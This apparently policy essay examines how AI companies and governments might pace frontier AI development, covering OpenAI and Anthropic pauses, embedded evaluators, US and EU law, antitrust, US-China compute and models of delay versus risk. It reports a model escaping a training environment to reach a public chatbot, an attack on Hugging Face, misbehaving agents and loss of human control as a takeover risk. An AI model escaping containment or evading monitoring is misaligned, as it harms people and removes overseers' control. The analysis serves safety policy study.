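| Anthropic, from November | Pretraining of its next model for at least six weeks, and general release of new frontier models | Smaller-scale research and sales of existing models |
| Anthropic, 14-day waiting period | Use of each new frontier model for capability research in its first 14 days | Capability research with older models |

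Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI's framework required part of the August pause because Astra might have reached the Critical level. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes this as the first time OpenAI had paused parts of its development for safety. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, still expected to release a new model soon but said the pause would affect later ones.

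The second pause followed the escape on September 20. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) attributes the escape to a configuration error. The model reached a public chatbot while looking up information. OpenAI said its monitoring raised an alarm within 15 minutes and reviewers received it three minutes later. The company abandoned that training run and planned a new one. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* confirms that both reinforcement learning and internal use of OpenAI's most advanced models later restarted.

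Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra was a different kind of restraint, because the model was nearly ready to sell. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said it fell short of company standards in alignment tests, according to Reuters. Customers waited about a month longer for a new model, a modest but significant delay in an industry that releases models so often.

Anthropic delayed pretraining because it wanted better alignment and better protection against theft of the model, according to Amodei, whom StanislavKrym (2026) quotes in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. No incident prompted the delay. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. For a company three months ahead of its nearest rival, six weeks would be half its lead.

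Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reports that Anthropic may extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January. The company's separate pause on general releases has no fixed end. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that this pause is meant to let safety and security measures keep up with development.

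The written policies were a poor guide to what the companies did. OpenAI had the firmer promise but applied it loosely. Anthropic had withdrawn its promise in February, yet it held back in November without any rule that clearly required it to. Public alarm after the attack on Hugging Face probably made restraint easier for both. Anthropic could also better afford it, with second-quarter revenue of over $11.5 billion to OpenAI's $6.7 billion. But OpenAI first paused when investors were already disappointed with its growth, so commercial pressure doesn't always prevent a pause.

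Each company also decided for itself when to stop and when to start again. Some readers of OpenAI's August announcement asked how outsiders could check that the company had met its new standards. One suggested that companies might start using "paused for safety" to excuse a training run that had gone badly.

### When a company will wait for its rivals

A simple model shows what it would take for companies to keep holding back. Two companies each choose whether to slow down or race, and invented numbers represent how much the first company values each outcome.

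| | Rival slows | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Company slows | 10 | 0 |
| Company races | 8 | 4 |

This company would most like both companies to slow, but it doesn't want to slow alone. If it thinks its rival will slow with probability *q*, slowing is worth 10*q* and racing is worth 8*q* + 4(1 − *q*), so it should slow if *q* is above two-thirds.

The more rivals a company has, the harder it is to be confident that all of them will slow down. If it has five rivals and is 90% sure of each one independently, the chance that all five slow down is only 59%. This is a problem for Anthropic's current policy, which commits it to delay when it has strong evidence that all its relevant competitors are acting safely. One secretive competitor is enough to keep Anthropic from getting that evidence.

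If racing while the rival slows is worth 12 instead of 8, because the winner could dominate the market, the company would race even if it were certain that its rival would slow. Better information wouldn't change that choice, but a penalty that lowers the payoff from racing by more than 4 would, because slowing would then be the better choice whatever the rival does.

The enforcement a slowdown needs depends on which table describes the industry. If companies prefer a shared slowdown, as many of their leaders say, reliable inspection might be enough. If they would rather win, someone has to be able to punish them if they don't slow down.

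### Embedded evaluators

The main new form of inspection is the use of embedded evaluators, outside assessors who have nearly as much access as an employee. In October 2026 Anthropic gave this access to six METR staff and compared them to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto what they publish, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and weaker rights to publish.

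In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed.

These arrangements could ease some of the suspicion about OpenAI's August pause, since someone inside the company could confirm that a training run had stopped. They will reassure rivals less if the best evidence is confidential, as it was in METR's October assessment of Anthropic. The power to request a delay also matters when companies release new models every few months, because a warning about a model might otherwise come out after the company has replaced it.

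These evaluators can tell the public, and perhaps the company's board, that something is wrong, but they can't stop a model themselves. Any further action depends on the company or the law.

### The accord, the executive order and the laws

On September 29, 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chip company Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes a one-page text that calls for four layers of controls and auditing. President Trump called the accord "morally binding". Amodei called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as proof that the companies were taking responsibility.

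| Measure | What it asks for | Can it stop a model? |
|---|---|---|
| White House accord, September 2026 | Controls that include outside evaluators and independent board oversight | No |
| Executive order, June 2026 | Voluntary government access to top models up to 30 days before release | Not by itself |
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | A published safety framework, incident reports within 15 days and protection for whistleblowers | No |
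| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | A published framework and incident reports within 72 hours | No |
| Illinois's SB 315, from January 2027 | Similar duties, with annual independent audits from 2028 | No |
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Testing, risk reduction, security and incident reports for the riskiest models | Yes, on the EU market |

The executive order disclaims any licensing requirement. On June 12, however, the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models under export controls, which normally restrict the supply of sensitive technology to foreigners. The models came back on July 1. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. An October analysis in Lawfare calls the result a licensing system in practice.

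The withdrawal shows that the US government can stop a released model quickly. But as of early November, officials were refusing to disclose how the testing framework worked. Without that information, companies can't prepare to meet the standard, and outsiders can't tell whether the government is responding to danger or to a political quarrel. Basu describes Amodei as a bogeyman to Trump's supporters, so a political quarrel is hard to dismiss as the explanation.

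The American state laws, by contrast, have public rules but little force. Their strongest feature may be that they turn voluntary frameworks into legal duties. Under California's SB 53, it can be illegal for a large developer to break a promise in the framework it publishes, which also gives companies a reason to promise less. New York's fines reach $1 million for a first violation, about what OpenAI earned every 20 minutes in the second quarter. The reporting rules should still help companies learn from small escapes. Illinois's audits go further than anything in California or New York, but the first ones are more than a year away.

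The European Union has the strongest formal powers. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can require a developer to reduce a serious risk, restrict a model or withdraw it from the market. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue. Europe is a large market, so the threat is credible. The powers are much less useful against a model that an American company trains and uses only internally, and the Hugging Face attack began with internal use of this kind.

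### Whether the industry can restrain itself

David Karpf, who writes about technology and politics, thinks it is a mistake to ask AI companies to set their own pace. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the dangers worse. But he argues that Amodei's moral concerns and financial interests can't be made to align, and points out that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's stock market listing.

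Karpf also rejects the comparison between METR and bank examiners. Banks listen to examiners because the government can impose serious penalties. Karpf sees METR as closer to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved the energy company Enron's books before Enron collapsed in 2001. That comparison is a little unfair about money, because Andersen had a large financial stake in keeping Enron happy, while Anthropic's policy says that outside reviewers of its risk reports shouldn't depend entirely on companies like Anthropic for their income. But Karpf is right that METR doesn't have similar penalties behind it.

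Amodei thinks competition can also improve behaviour. In the second pacing essay, he describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice had drawn them to Anthropic, and says those companies then become much more interested in that practice. There is some evidence for this "race to the top". OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted safety frameworks within months of Anthropic's first one, and OpenAI announced its embedded assessors a month after Anthropic did. But companies can also copy weakened commitments, as GovAI worried when Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic pulls its rivals toward superintelligence as well as toward better practices, and he considers even the best of those practices inadequate.

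Karpf published this criticism on September 17, before Anthropic delayed its training and Altman said OpenAI would put off its own listing until it could "make confident safety decisions". Those decisions weaken the claim that self-interest always prevails, but they don't show that companies will do the same next time, when they may need to wait six months and a rival may be about to release something better.

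The practical disagreement is fairly narrow, since Amodei wants regulation too. Karpf thinks the rules Anthropic favours would happen to benefit Anthropic, and instead wants strictly enforced liability for companies whose products hack websites. Amodei supports liability for companies that fail to take reasonable care. In a case like Hugging Face's, Amodei's approach would require the victim to show that OpenAI had been careless. A stricter rule would make OpenAI pay even if it had taken every sensible precaution, giving it more reason not to run a risky test at all.

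### The antitrust problem

If no company wants to slow down alone, companies could agree to slow down together, but American law makes this risky. The Sherman Act forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts are especially suspicious of agreements to limit output. If the leading companies agreed to train fewer models, customers could sue for three times their losses.

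A good motive might not protect AI companies from antitrust law if they agree to slow down together. In 1978 a society of engineers argued before the US Supreme Court that its ban on competitive bidding kept the public safe from badly designed structures. The Court rejected this defence because it amounted to a claim that competition itself was harmful. Companies that defended a joint slowdown as a safety measure would be making a similar claim.

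The law restricts agreements but doesn't stop companies from imitating each other, so a company can slow down by itself and hope that others follow. Companies can also generally lobby together for a law that would slow all of them. Shared safety tests and incident reports are probably easier to defend than a shared limit on training. A public promise to slow down if rivals do the same is harder to defend than the tests and reports but easier than the limit, and a cautious lawyer might worry that it looks like an invitation to collude.

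Proposals like Pachocki's common limits on perplexity are the most exposed to antitrust challenges, because the agreement itself would restrict how capable the companies' products could be. Congress could fix this with an exemption, as it partly did for joint research in 1984. The exemption would have to be narrow, because the biggest companies would have a strong incentive to use "safety" as an excuse to keep prices high or shut out smaller competitors.

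### Whether the US can slow down without losing to China

Even a law that bound every American company wouldn't bind Chinese ones. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Avi Parrack of Forethought, a research organisation, argues that the US has room to slow down anyway. Parrack says America's real advantage is its computing power, about nine times China's, rather than its research lead of a few months.

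With more computing power, a company can run more experiments and employ more AI researchers, which speeds up its research. Parrack estimates that a leading American company has about 3.5 times the computing power of a Chinese counterpart, which might make its research 1.9 times as fast. The American company could therefore slow down considerably before it fell behind. The US could also run far more AI in its economy and armed forces. For example, if China has one unit of computing power and uses half of it for research, and the US has nine units and uses the same half unit for research, the US has 8.5 units left to China's 0.5, or 17 times as much.

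Parrack also thinks racing wastes time. OpenAI's failures led to forced pauses and a cancelled release, and the company has notified more than 100 organisations about misbehaving agents. A steadier pace might have avoided some of this. A lead is also worth little if spies can copy the models overnight, so time spent protecting them from theft may do more to preserve the lead than another month of research.

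Parrack considers the objections that China might pool its computing while American companies keep theirs separate, and that export controls on chips might fail. We can estimate how much these matter by extending Parrack's numbers, in which research speed seems to rise with roughly the square root of computing power (√3.5 ≈ 1.9). Suppose four American companies share the nine units equally, so that each has 2.25, and China pools its computing and uses half of it for research. The table assumes that the American company starts ahead by six months of Chinese progress.

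| Situation | US company's speed relative to China's | How long the lead lasts |
|---|---|---|
| US company spends 64% of its computing on research | 1.7 | It grows |
| US company accepts a 15% cap | 0.82 | Nearly 3 years |
| 15% cap, and China triples its computing | 0.47 | 11 months |
| US company stops all research | 0 | 6 months |

By this estimate, pooling alone isn't a strong objection to pacing, since even a strict cap would leave years before China caught up. A failure of export controls would be much more serious. The figures don't include theft or differences in skill, and both could change the situation quickly.

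Parrack's third objection is that the US might lose its lead by accident. The US government could lift the cap if China got too close, but it might not notice, because a secret Chinese project would be hard to measure. This is another reason to keep computing power in reserve.

The argument supports moderate pacing better than a very long slowdown. America's lead is far too short for the many years of slower progress that Lifland wants, so that plan would probably need a deal with China. Lifland criticises Amodei for saying so little about such a deal.

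Amodei wants the US to seek international coordination with China while keeping chips out of Chinese hands. Mowshowitz reports that Amodei is asking Congress for three bills on this. Strong export controls would protect the computing advantage that makes pacing feasible, and might give China a reason to negotiate. They could also convince China's leaders that the US cares more about winning than about safety. So far, Amodei notes, the White House has taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline would help the two governments warn each other about an escaped model, but wouldn't limit what either country could train.

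## What does slower growth buy?

A country that slows AI development gives up some of AI's benefits and perhaps some of its lead, so it matters how much time a slowdown gains and how much safer that time makes people. The AI Futures Project has modelled how long various rules would delay more capable AI. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), the economist Li Gan estimates how much different uses of a company's computing power would lower the chance of catastrophe.

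### How much time each rule gains

In the Project's model, AI gets better at coding and at choosing experiments, and each improvement brings the next one sooner. The model uses a fixed forecast for the supply of computing power, and it currently predicts very fast growth. After METR estimated how much Anthropic had sped up, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all forecast that AI would probably be able to replace the best human AI researchers sometime in 2027, unless someone deliberately slowed AI progress.

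| Measure | Main assumption | Modelled delay |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting period of 60 to 90 days | Starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement | About 2 months to full automation of AI research, and 3.5 to 5 months to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
| Waiting period of 14 days | Stays in force throughout the fast growth | About 2 weeks and 4 weeks to the same milestones |
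| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | Other research continues | 2 to 3 days to dangerous capabilities |
| Cap of 15% on capability research | Starts in January 2027 | About a year |

Lifland's published estimates for waiting periods and the training delay are medians of wide ranges. The 60-to-90-day estimate is generous, because Amodei's proposal would cover only significantly more capable models. Larsen and Dean, who made the rough estimate for the cap, think a year is most likely too little to prevent an AI takeover. They would use the year to set up something more durable, such as Plan A or Plan S.

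### Why delaying one training run gains so little

Pretraining is only one way to improve the next model. During Anthropic's six-week delay, its staff can keep testing methods on smaller models, with help from the models they already have. They can then apply what they learned to the big run, so the new model arrives later but is better than it would have been. Losing two or three days out of 42 is like doing research at 93% to 95% of full speed for six weeks. Lifland thinks the true delay is slightly longer than the modeled delay, but still very short.

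Stopping all capability research for six weeks would gain more time, though still less than six weeks if the company kept adding chips. Gan's model helps to explain this. It covers the period between AI that can automate coding and AI that outperforms top experts in every field, which lasts 18 months at full speed. Computing power doubles every six months and research speed rises with its square root, so research capacity doubles every 12 months. In suitable units, the research done by month *t* is

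2^(*t*/12) − 1.

By this formula, a company that did no capability research for the first six weeks would reach the end about 15 days late. If it instead stopped for the six weeks just before the end, it would be about 39 days late. It can quickly make up for an early stop because it will have many more chips later.

### When the extra time comes

A cap has the same weakness. Suppose a company that uses 64% of its computing for capability research, as in Larsen and Dean's example, has to cut this to 15%. Its research immediately slows to √(15/64), or 48%, of its previous speed. By Gan's formula, the company would take 27 months instead of 18, a delay not far from Larsen and Dean's estimate of a year. But about six of the nine extra months would come in the first half of the company's progress, when its models are weaker, because later even 15% of its computing would be a great deal.

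A waiting period gains more of its time later. The 60-to-90-day version adds about two months before AI research is fully automated, and another month and a half to three months between then and when AI can do nearly all white-collar work. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) think caps are about as good as waiting periods, or slightly better. Politics aside, they would combine the two, so that the cap slows research immediately and the waiting period keeps slowing it in the long run.

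As in its argument for safety cases, the AI Futures Project prefers extra time late in AI development to extra time early on. That makes sense for alignment research, which more capable AIs can help with, but not for every protection. If a vaccine factory takes three years to build, construction has to start at least three years before the danger arrives, however capable AI is in the meantime. Extra time early on also lets companies improve their security before they have very dangerous models that someone could steal.

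*How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* warns that pausing and resuming too early may add no time during the critical period, and could shorten it. The post argues that limits regulators can adjust would be better, such as a tax or a cap that rises at a variable rate. This seems sensible if regulators can tell when the critical period has begun, but they may not be able to.

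### What drives AI progress

All these delays depend on what makes AI research faster. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025), progress in methods depends on the computing available for experiments. If computing grows half as fast, the length of tasks AI can complete also grows half as fast, so restricting computing would work very well. But the model assumes that AI can't set off runaway improvement in software without more computing, and many advocates of pacing fear that it can.

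Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, thinks METR gave AI too much credit for Anthropic's faster progress. As AI made researchers more productive, Anthropic had good reason to give them more computing as well. Allowing for this, Tadepalli attributes less than half of the acceleration to AI, where METR's guess was about 80%. Tadepalli uses a formula in which progress is proportional to

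labour^0.55 × computing^0.45.

If a cap reduced research computing from 64% to 15% of the total and labour stayed the same, progress would slow to about 52% of its previous speed. AI systems that do research also run on chips, so the cap could reduce labour too and slow progress further. A waiting period mainly affects labour. If using older models halved the effective amount of labour, progress would slow less, to 68% of its previous speed.

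The dates in these models can also depend heavily on a single assumption. *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026) adapts the Project's model and assumes that AI improves more slowly at judging which research will lead to real improvements and not just better scores. With no pacing, this moves the date at which AI outperforms top experts from June 2027 to February 2029, a 20-month difference that is larger than any delay in the table. The Project may well be right about which rules gain more time, but its estimates in days and weeks look more precise than they are.

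### Gan's model of computing and risk

At full speed, Gan's company uses 50% of its computing for capability research, 5% for safety research and 45% for customers. Capability research produces more dangerous models, while safety research builds up knowledge that makes every later model less dangerous. Computing for customers has no direct effect on the danger, but customers lose services if the company uses it for something else.

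The catastrophe in the model is a permanent loss of human control over AI. The hazard is the chance per month that this happens, given that it hasn't happened yet:

(state hazard + step hazard × speed of progress) × e^(−*S*).

A companion paper, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), defines state hazard as the danger of having a model of a given capability in use. This danger builds up every month. Step hazard is the danger of training a stronger model whose properties nobody knows yet, and it builds up with each gain in capability. *S* is safety knowledge. If the total hazard over the whole period is *H*, the chance of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−*H*).

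Gan takes the most important numbers from the example behind the AI Futures Project's risk ceiling, in which safety cases lower the chance of an AI takeover from 75% to about 40%. Gan treats the 40% as the result of a 12-month pause at the start and works out how productive safety research would have to be to achieve it. A month of safety work, at the usual 5% of computing, would have to reduce all later hazard by about 8%. The Project offered its figures only "for the sake of example", so Gan's results follow from those judgements and are not estimates of the real risk.

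Safety research also has diminishing returns. Half of the learning comes from studying the models a company already has in use, which takes no dedicated computing. The other half rises with the square root of safety's share of computing. Doubling that share from 5% to 10% therefore speeds up learning by only about a fifth.

The regulator in the model tries to minimize the chance of catastrophe within two limits. Customers can lose at most 11.5% of the value of the services they would have received during the period (about two months' worth), and no capability can arrive more than 12 months late.

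| Rule | Computing for safety | Chance of catastrophe | Longest delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 5% | 75% | None |
| Constant extra safety work, taken from customers | 14.8% | 57.7% | None |
| The same cost to customers, in two stages | 25.8%, then 5% | 52.1% | None |
| The same cost to customers, in twelve stages | Over a third at first, falling to 5% | 51.0% | None |
| Twelve stages, with research cuts also allowed | Varies | 50.1% to 51.0% | Up to half a month |

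Spending early helps because knowledge gained at the start protects against everything that follows, and because customers lose less when the company has fewer chips and weaker models. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead, the twelve-stage rule lowers it to about 14%. In both cases the rule removes nearly half of the total hazard.

### Why slowing research adds less than a point

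The best rule that also slows capability research improves on the customer-funded rule by at most 0.91 percentage points. Gan compares rules that impose the same small loss on customers, so this result doesn't show that pacing is nearly useless. Slowing research quickly uses up the allowed loss because every later model reaches customers late. It also delays the end of capability research, when its computing becomes available for other uses.

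Taking a little more safety computing from research would reduce the hazard 25% more than taking it from customers, because safety knowledge would have longer to build up. But if customers could use all the freed computing at the end, they would lose about 68% more in services when it came from research, making research the worse source at this budget. If they couldn't use the freed computing, research would be the better source, but the allowance still wouldn't be enough for much delay.

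The result changes if society accepts a larger cost. The ranges in this table depend on how much of the freed computing can be used by customers.

| Services customers can lose | Risk with safety funded by customers only | Risk with research cuts also allowed | Longest delay with research cuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11.5% | 51% | 50% to 51% | Up to half a month |
| 34.5% | 36% | 28% to 34% | 1 to 2.3 months |
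| 69.1% | 30% | 15% to 21% | 2.8 to 5.1 months |

So Gan's model supports spending heavily on safety immediately, without waiting for agreement on a slowdown, but it doesn't support relying on that spending alone. The spending would still leave a 51% chance of losing control, which is terrible. The chance is lower, at 40%, with the assumed 12-month pause and no extra safety computing.

The better choice also depends on how a company divides its computing at the start. Once capability research takes more than about 64% of computing, it is a better source of computing for safety than customers are, however much customers can use. Anthropic's accounts show that at least 73% of its spending on computing in the first half of 2026 went to uses other than serving paying customers, though this includes free users and internal use as well as research. For a company like that, slowing research may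 be the better choice even on Gan's terms. The AI Futures Project's plan would give customers at least 70% of computing. That would probably be the wrong direction for a company already close to Gan's starting point, but not for one that uses most of its computing for research.

Earlier work left out this choice. Gan describes a 2026 model by Bueno de Mesquita and co-authors in which competing firms, or a single planner, decide once how to divide resources between speed and safety. In such a model, more safety always means less speed. Gan adds customers as another source of computing and lets the division change over time, so safety can improve without delay.

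Gan also tests whether a regulator could choose a fixed rule before knowing how safety research works. Across ten versions of the model in which safety research doesn't advance capability, a rule chosen in advance came within 0.15 points of the best comparable rule at the smallest budget in the table. If safety research also made models more capable, the rule could fall several points short of the best one. These results are encouraging for planning under uncertainty, but Gan models one company's computing, which is much simpler than a whole society's protections, and assumes that the regulator can see and enforce how the company uses it.

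Safety researchers also probably couldn't make good use of a third of a company's computing straight away, because chips can't replace good ideas or people who know which experiments to run. Gan cites a week in 2026 when safety work took about 6% of Anthropic's research computing.

### Longer exposure and the value of a month

As with the monthly risk ceiling, stretching out the dangerous period can increase the total risk. Suppose a stage of development has a state hazard of 1% a month and a total step hazard of 6%. The hazards add up to 12% if the stage takes six months and 18% if it takes twelve, because people live with the same models for longer. Safety work would have to cut the 18% by more than a third for the slower path to be safer.

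Gan's baseline, in which each month of safety work removes about 8% of later hazard, easily passes this kind of test. But if safety work is less than about 16% as productive, removing less than 1.4% a month, Gan finds that slightly reducing capability research makes catastrophe more likely. There is no agreed way to measure the real figure.

This uncertainty also affects the proposed risk ceiling of 1% a month. Gan (2026) calculates in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* that, without added safety knowledge, the final model's hazard would be about 57 times the ceiling. Reducing it to the ceiling would require almost six halvings. At 8% a month, this would take nearly four years of ordinary safety work, while at 1.4% it would take about 24 years. More computing would help, but a government that promised both a low ceiling and a short deadline might be unable to keep both promises.

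Companies could learn something about how productive safety research is by recording how much each project reduced bad behaviour in tests the researchers hadn't seen. These results wouldn't show how much a project reduced the chance of a catastrophe, especially one caused by a model much more capable than those tested.

### Bostrom on the cost of waiting

The strongest case against long delays is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), which compares developing superintelligence to having risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. About 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligence might cure most of what kills them. Bostrom counts only the interests of people alive now.

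In the simplest version, people have 40 years left on average, but a successful superintelligence would extend this to 1,400. Launching it immediately with a risk *x* of killing everyone raises average life expectancy if

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any risk below about 97%. This is a comparison between launching now and never launching. It doesn't mean that people should accept a 97% risk when they could wait for a safer launch.

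Bostrom therefore adds safety progress to the model. People still die during the wait, but the risk of launching falls. In a simplified form of this model, if people die at a rate *m* per year and safety work lowers the risk at a rate *k*, waiting is worthwhile until the remaining risk falls to roughly *m* / (*m* + *k*). The table starts with a 25% risk and uses a death rate of 2.5% a year, which corresponds to 40 remaining years of life.

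| Yearly fall in the risk | Best wait |
|---|---|
| 5% | None |
| 20% | About 4 years |
| 50% | Nearly 3 years |
| 90% | About 1.4 years |

The best wait for superintelligence is longest when safety progress is moderate. If progress is very slow, waiting achieves little, and if it is very fast, people don't need to wait long. Placing less value on distant years generally favors longer waits, unless life after superintelligence would be much better than life now.

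However, assuming a constant death rate overstates how many people would die during a short wait. About 170,000 people die each day, which is about 0.75% of the world's population a year, not 2.5%, because many people are young. At 0.75%, the best wait in the table's first row rises from zero to about 13 years. The best wait is probably somewhat shorter than that, since the people alive today will die at a higher rate as they age, but the recommendation to launch at once depends heavily on the constant rate.

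In *full speed ahead*, Häggström calls *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds abhorrent in the present circumstances. Bostrom says in a note to the online version that the paper leaves out the aim of minimising existential risk and that a full answer would have to consider other factors too. The choice of whose interests count may matter more than any of the numbers. Someone who also cares about future generations could reasonably wait much longer, as in Bostrom's earlier calculation.

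Even on the narrower view, Bostrom argues that the best plan under many assumptions is to reach the capability quickly and then pause briefly before using it fully ("swift to harbor, slow to berth"). Like the AI Futures Project, he therefore values time late in development more than time early on. The plan requires the company to stop when it is closest to the reward, and Bostrom warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

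### Leakage to rivals

Gan's main model has one company and represents a rival only through the 12-month limit on delay. The AI Futures Project estimates that China is 4 to 8 months behind the US but would need about a year to catch up if American development stopped. Chinese companies learn from American models and methods, partly by training on the models' outputs (distillation), so slowing the leader slows them too. The US would therefore lose less of its lead in the first months of a slowdown than the size of that lead alone would suggest.

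A cap preserves this advantage better than a waiting period that applies only to a company's own research. During the wait, a Chinese developer could buy access to the newest model and use it for research, or train on its outputs, before the American company could do the same. elifland and romeo distinguish these internal waits from ones that also cover public release. Delaying public release would reduce how much Chinese developers gain this way, but customers would also have to wait, and defenders couldn't use a new model before it starts speeding up research on the next one.
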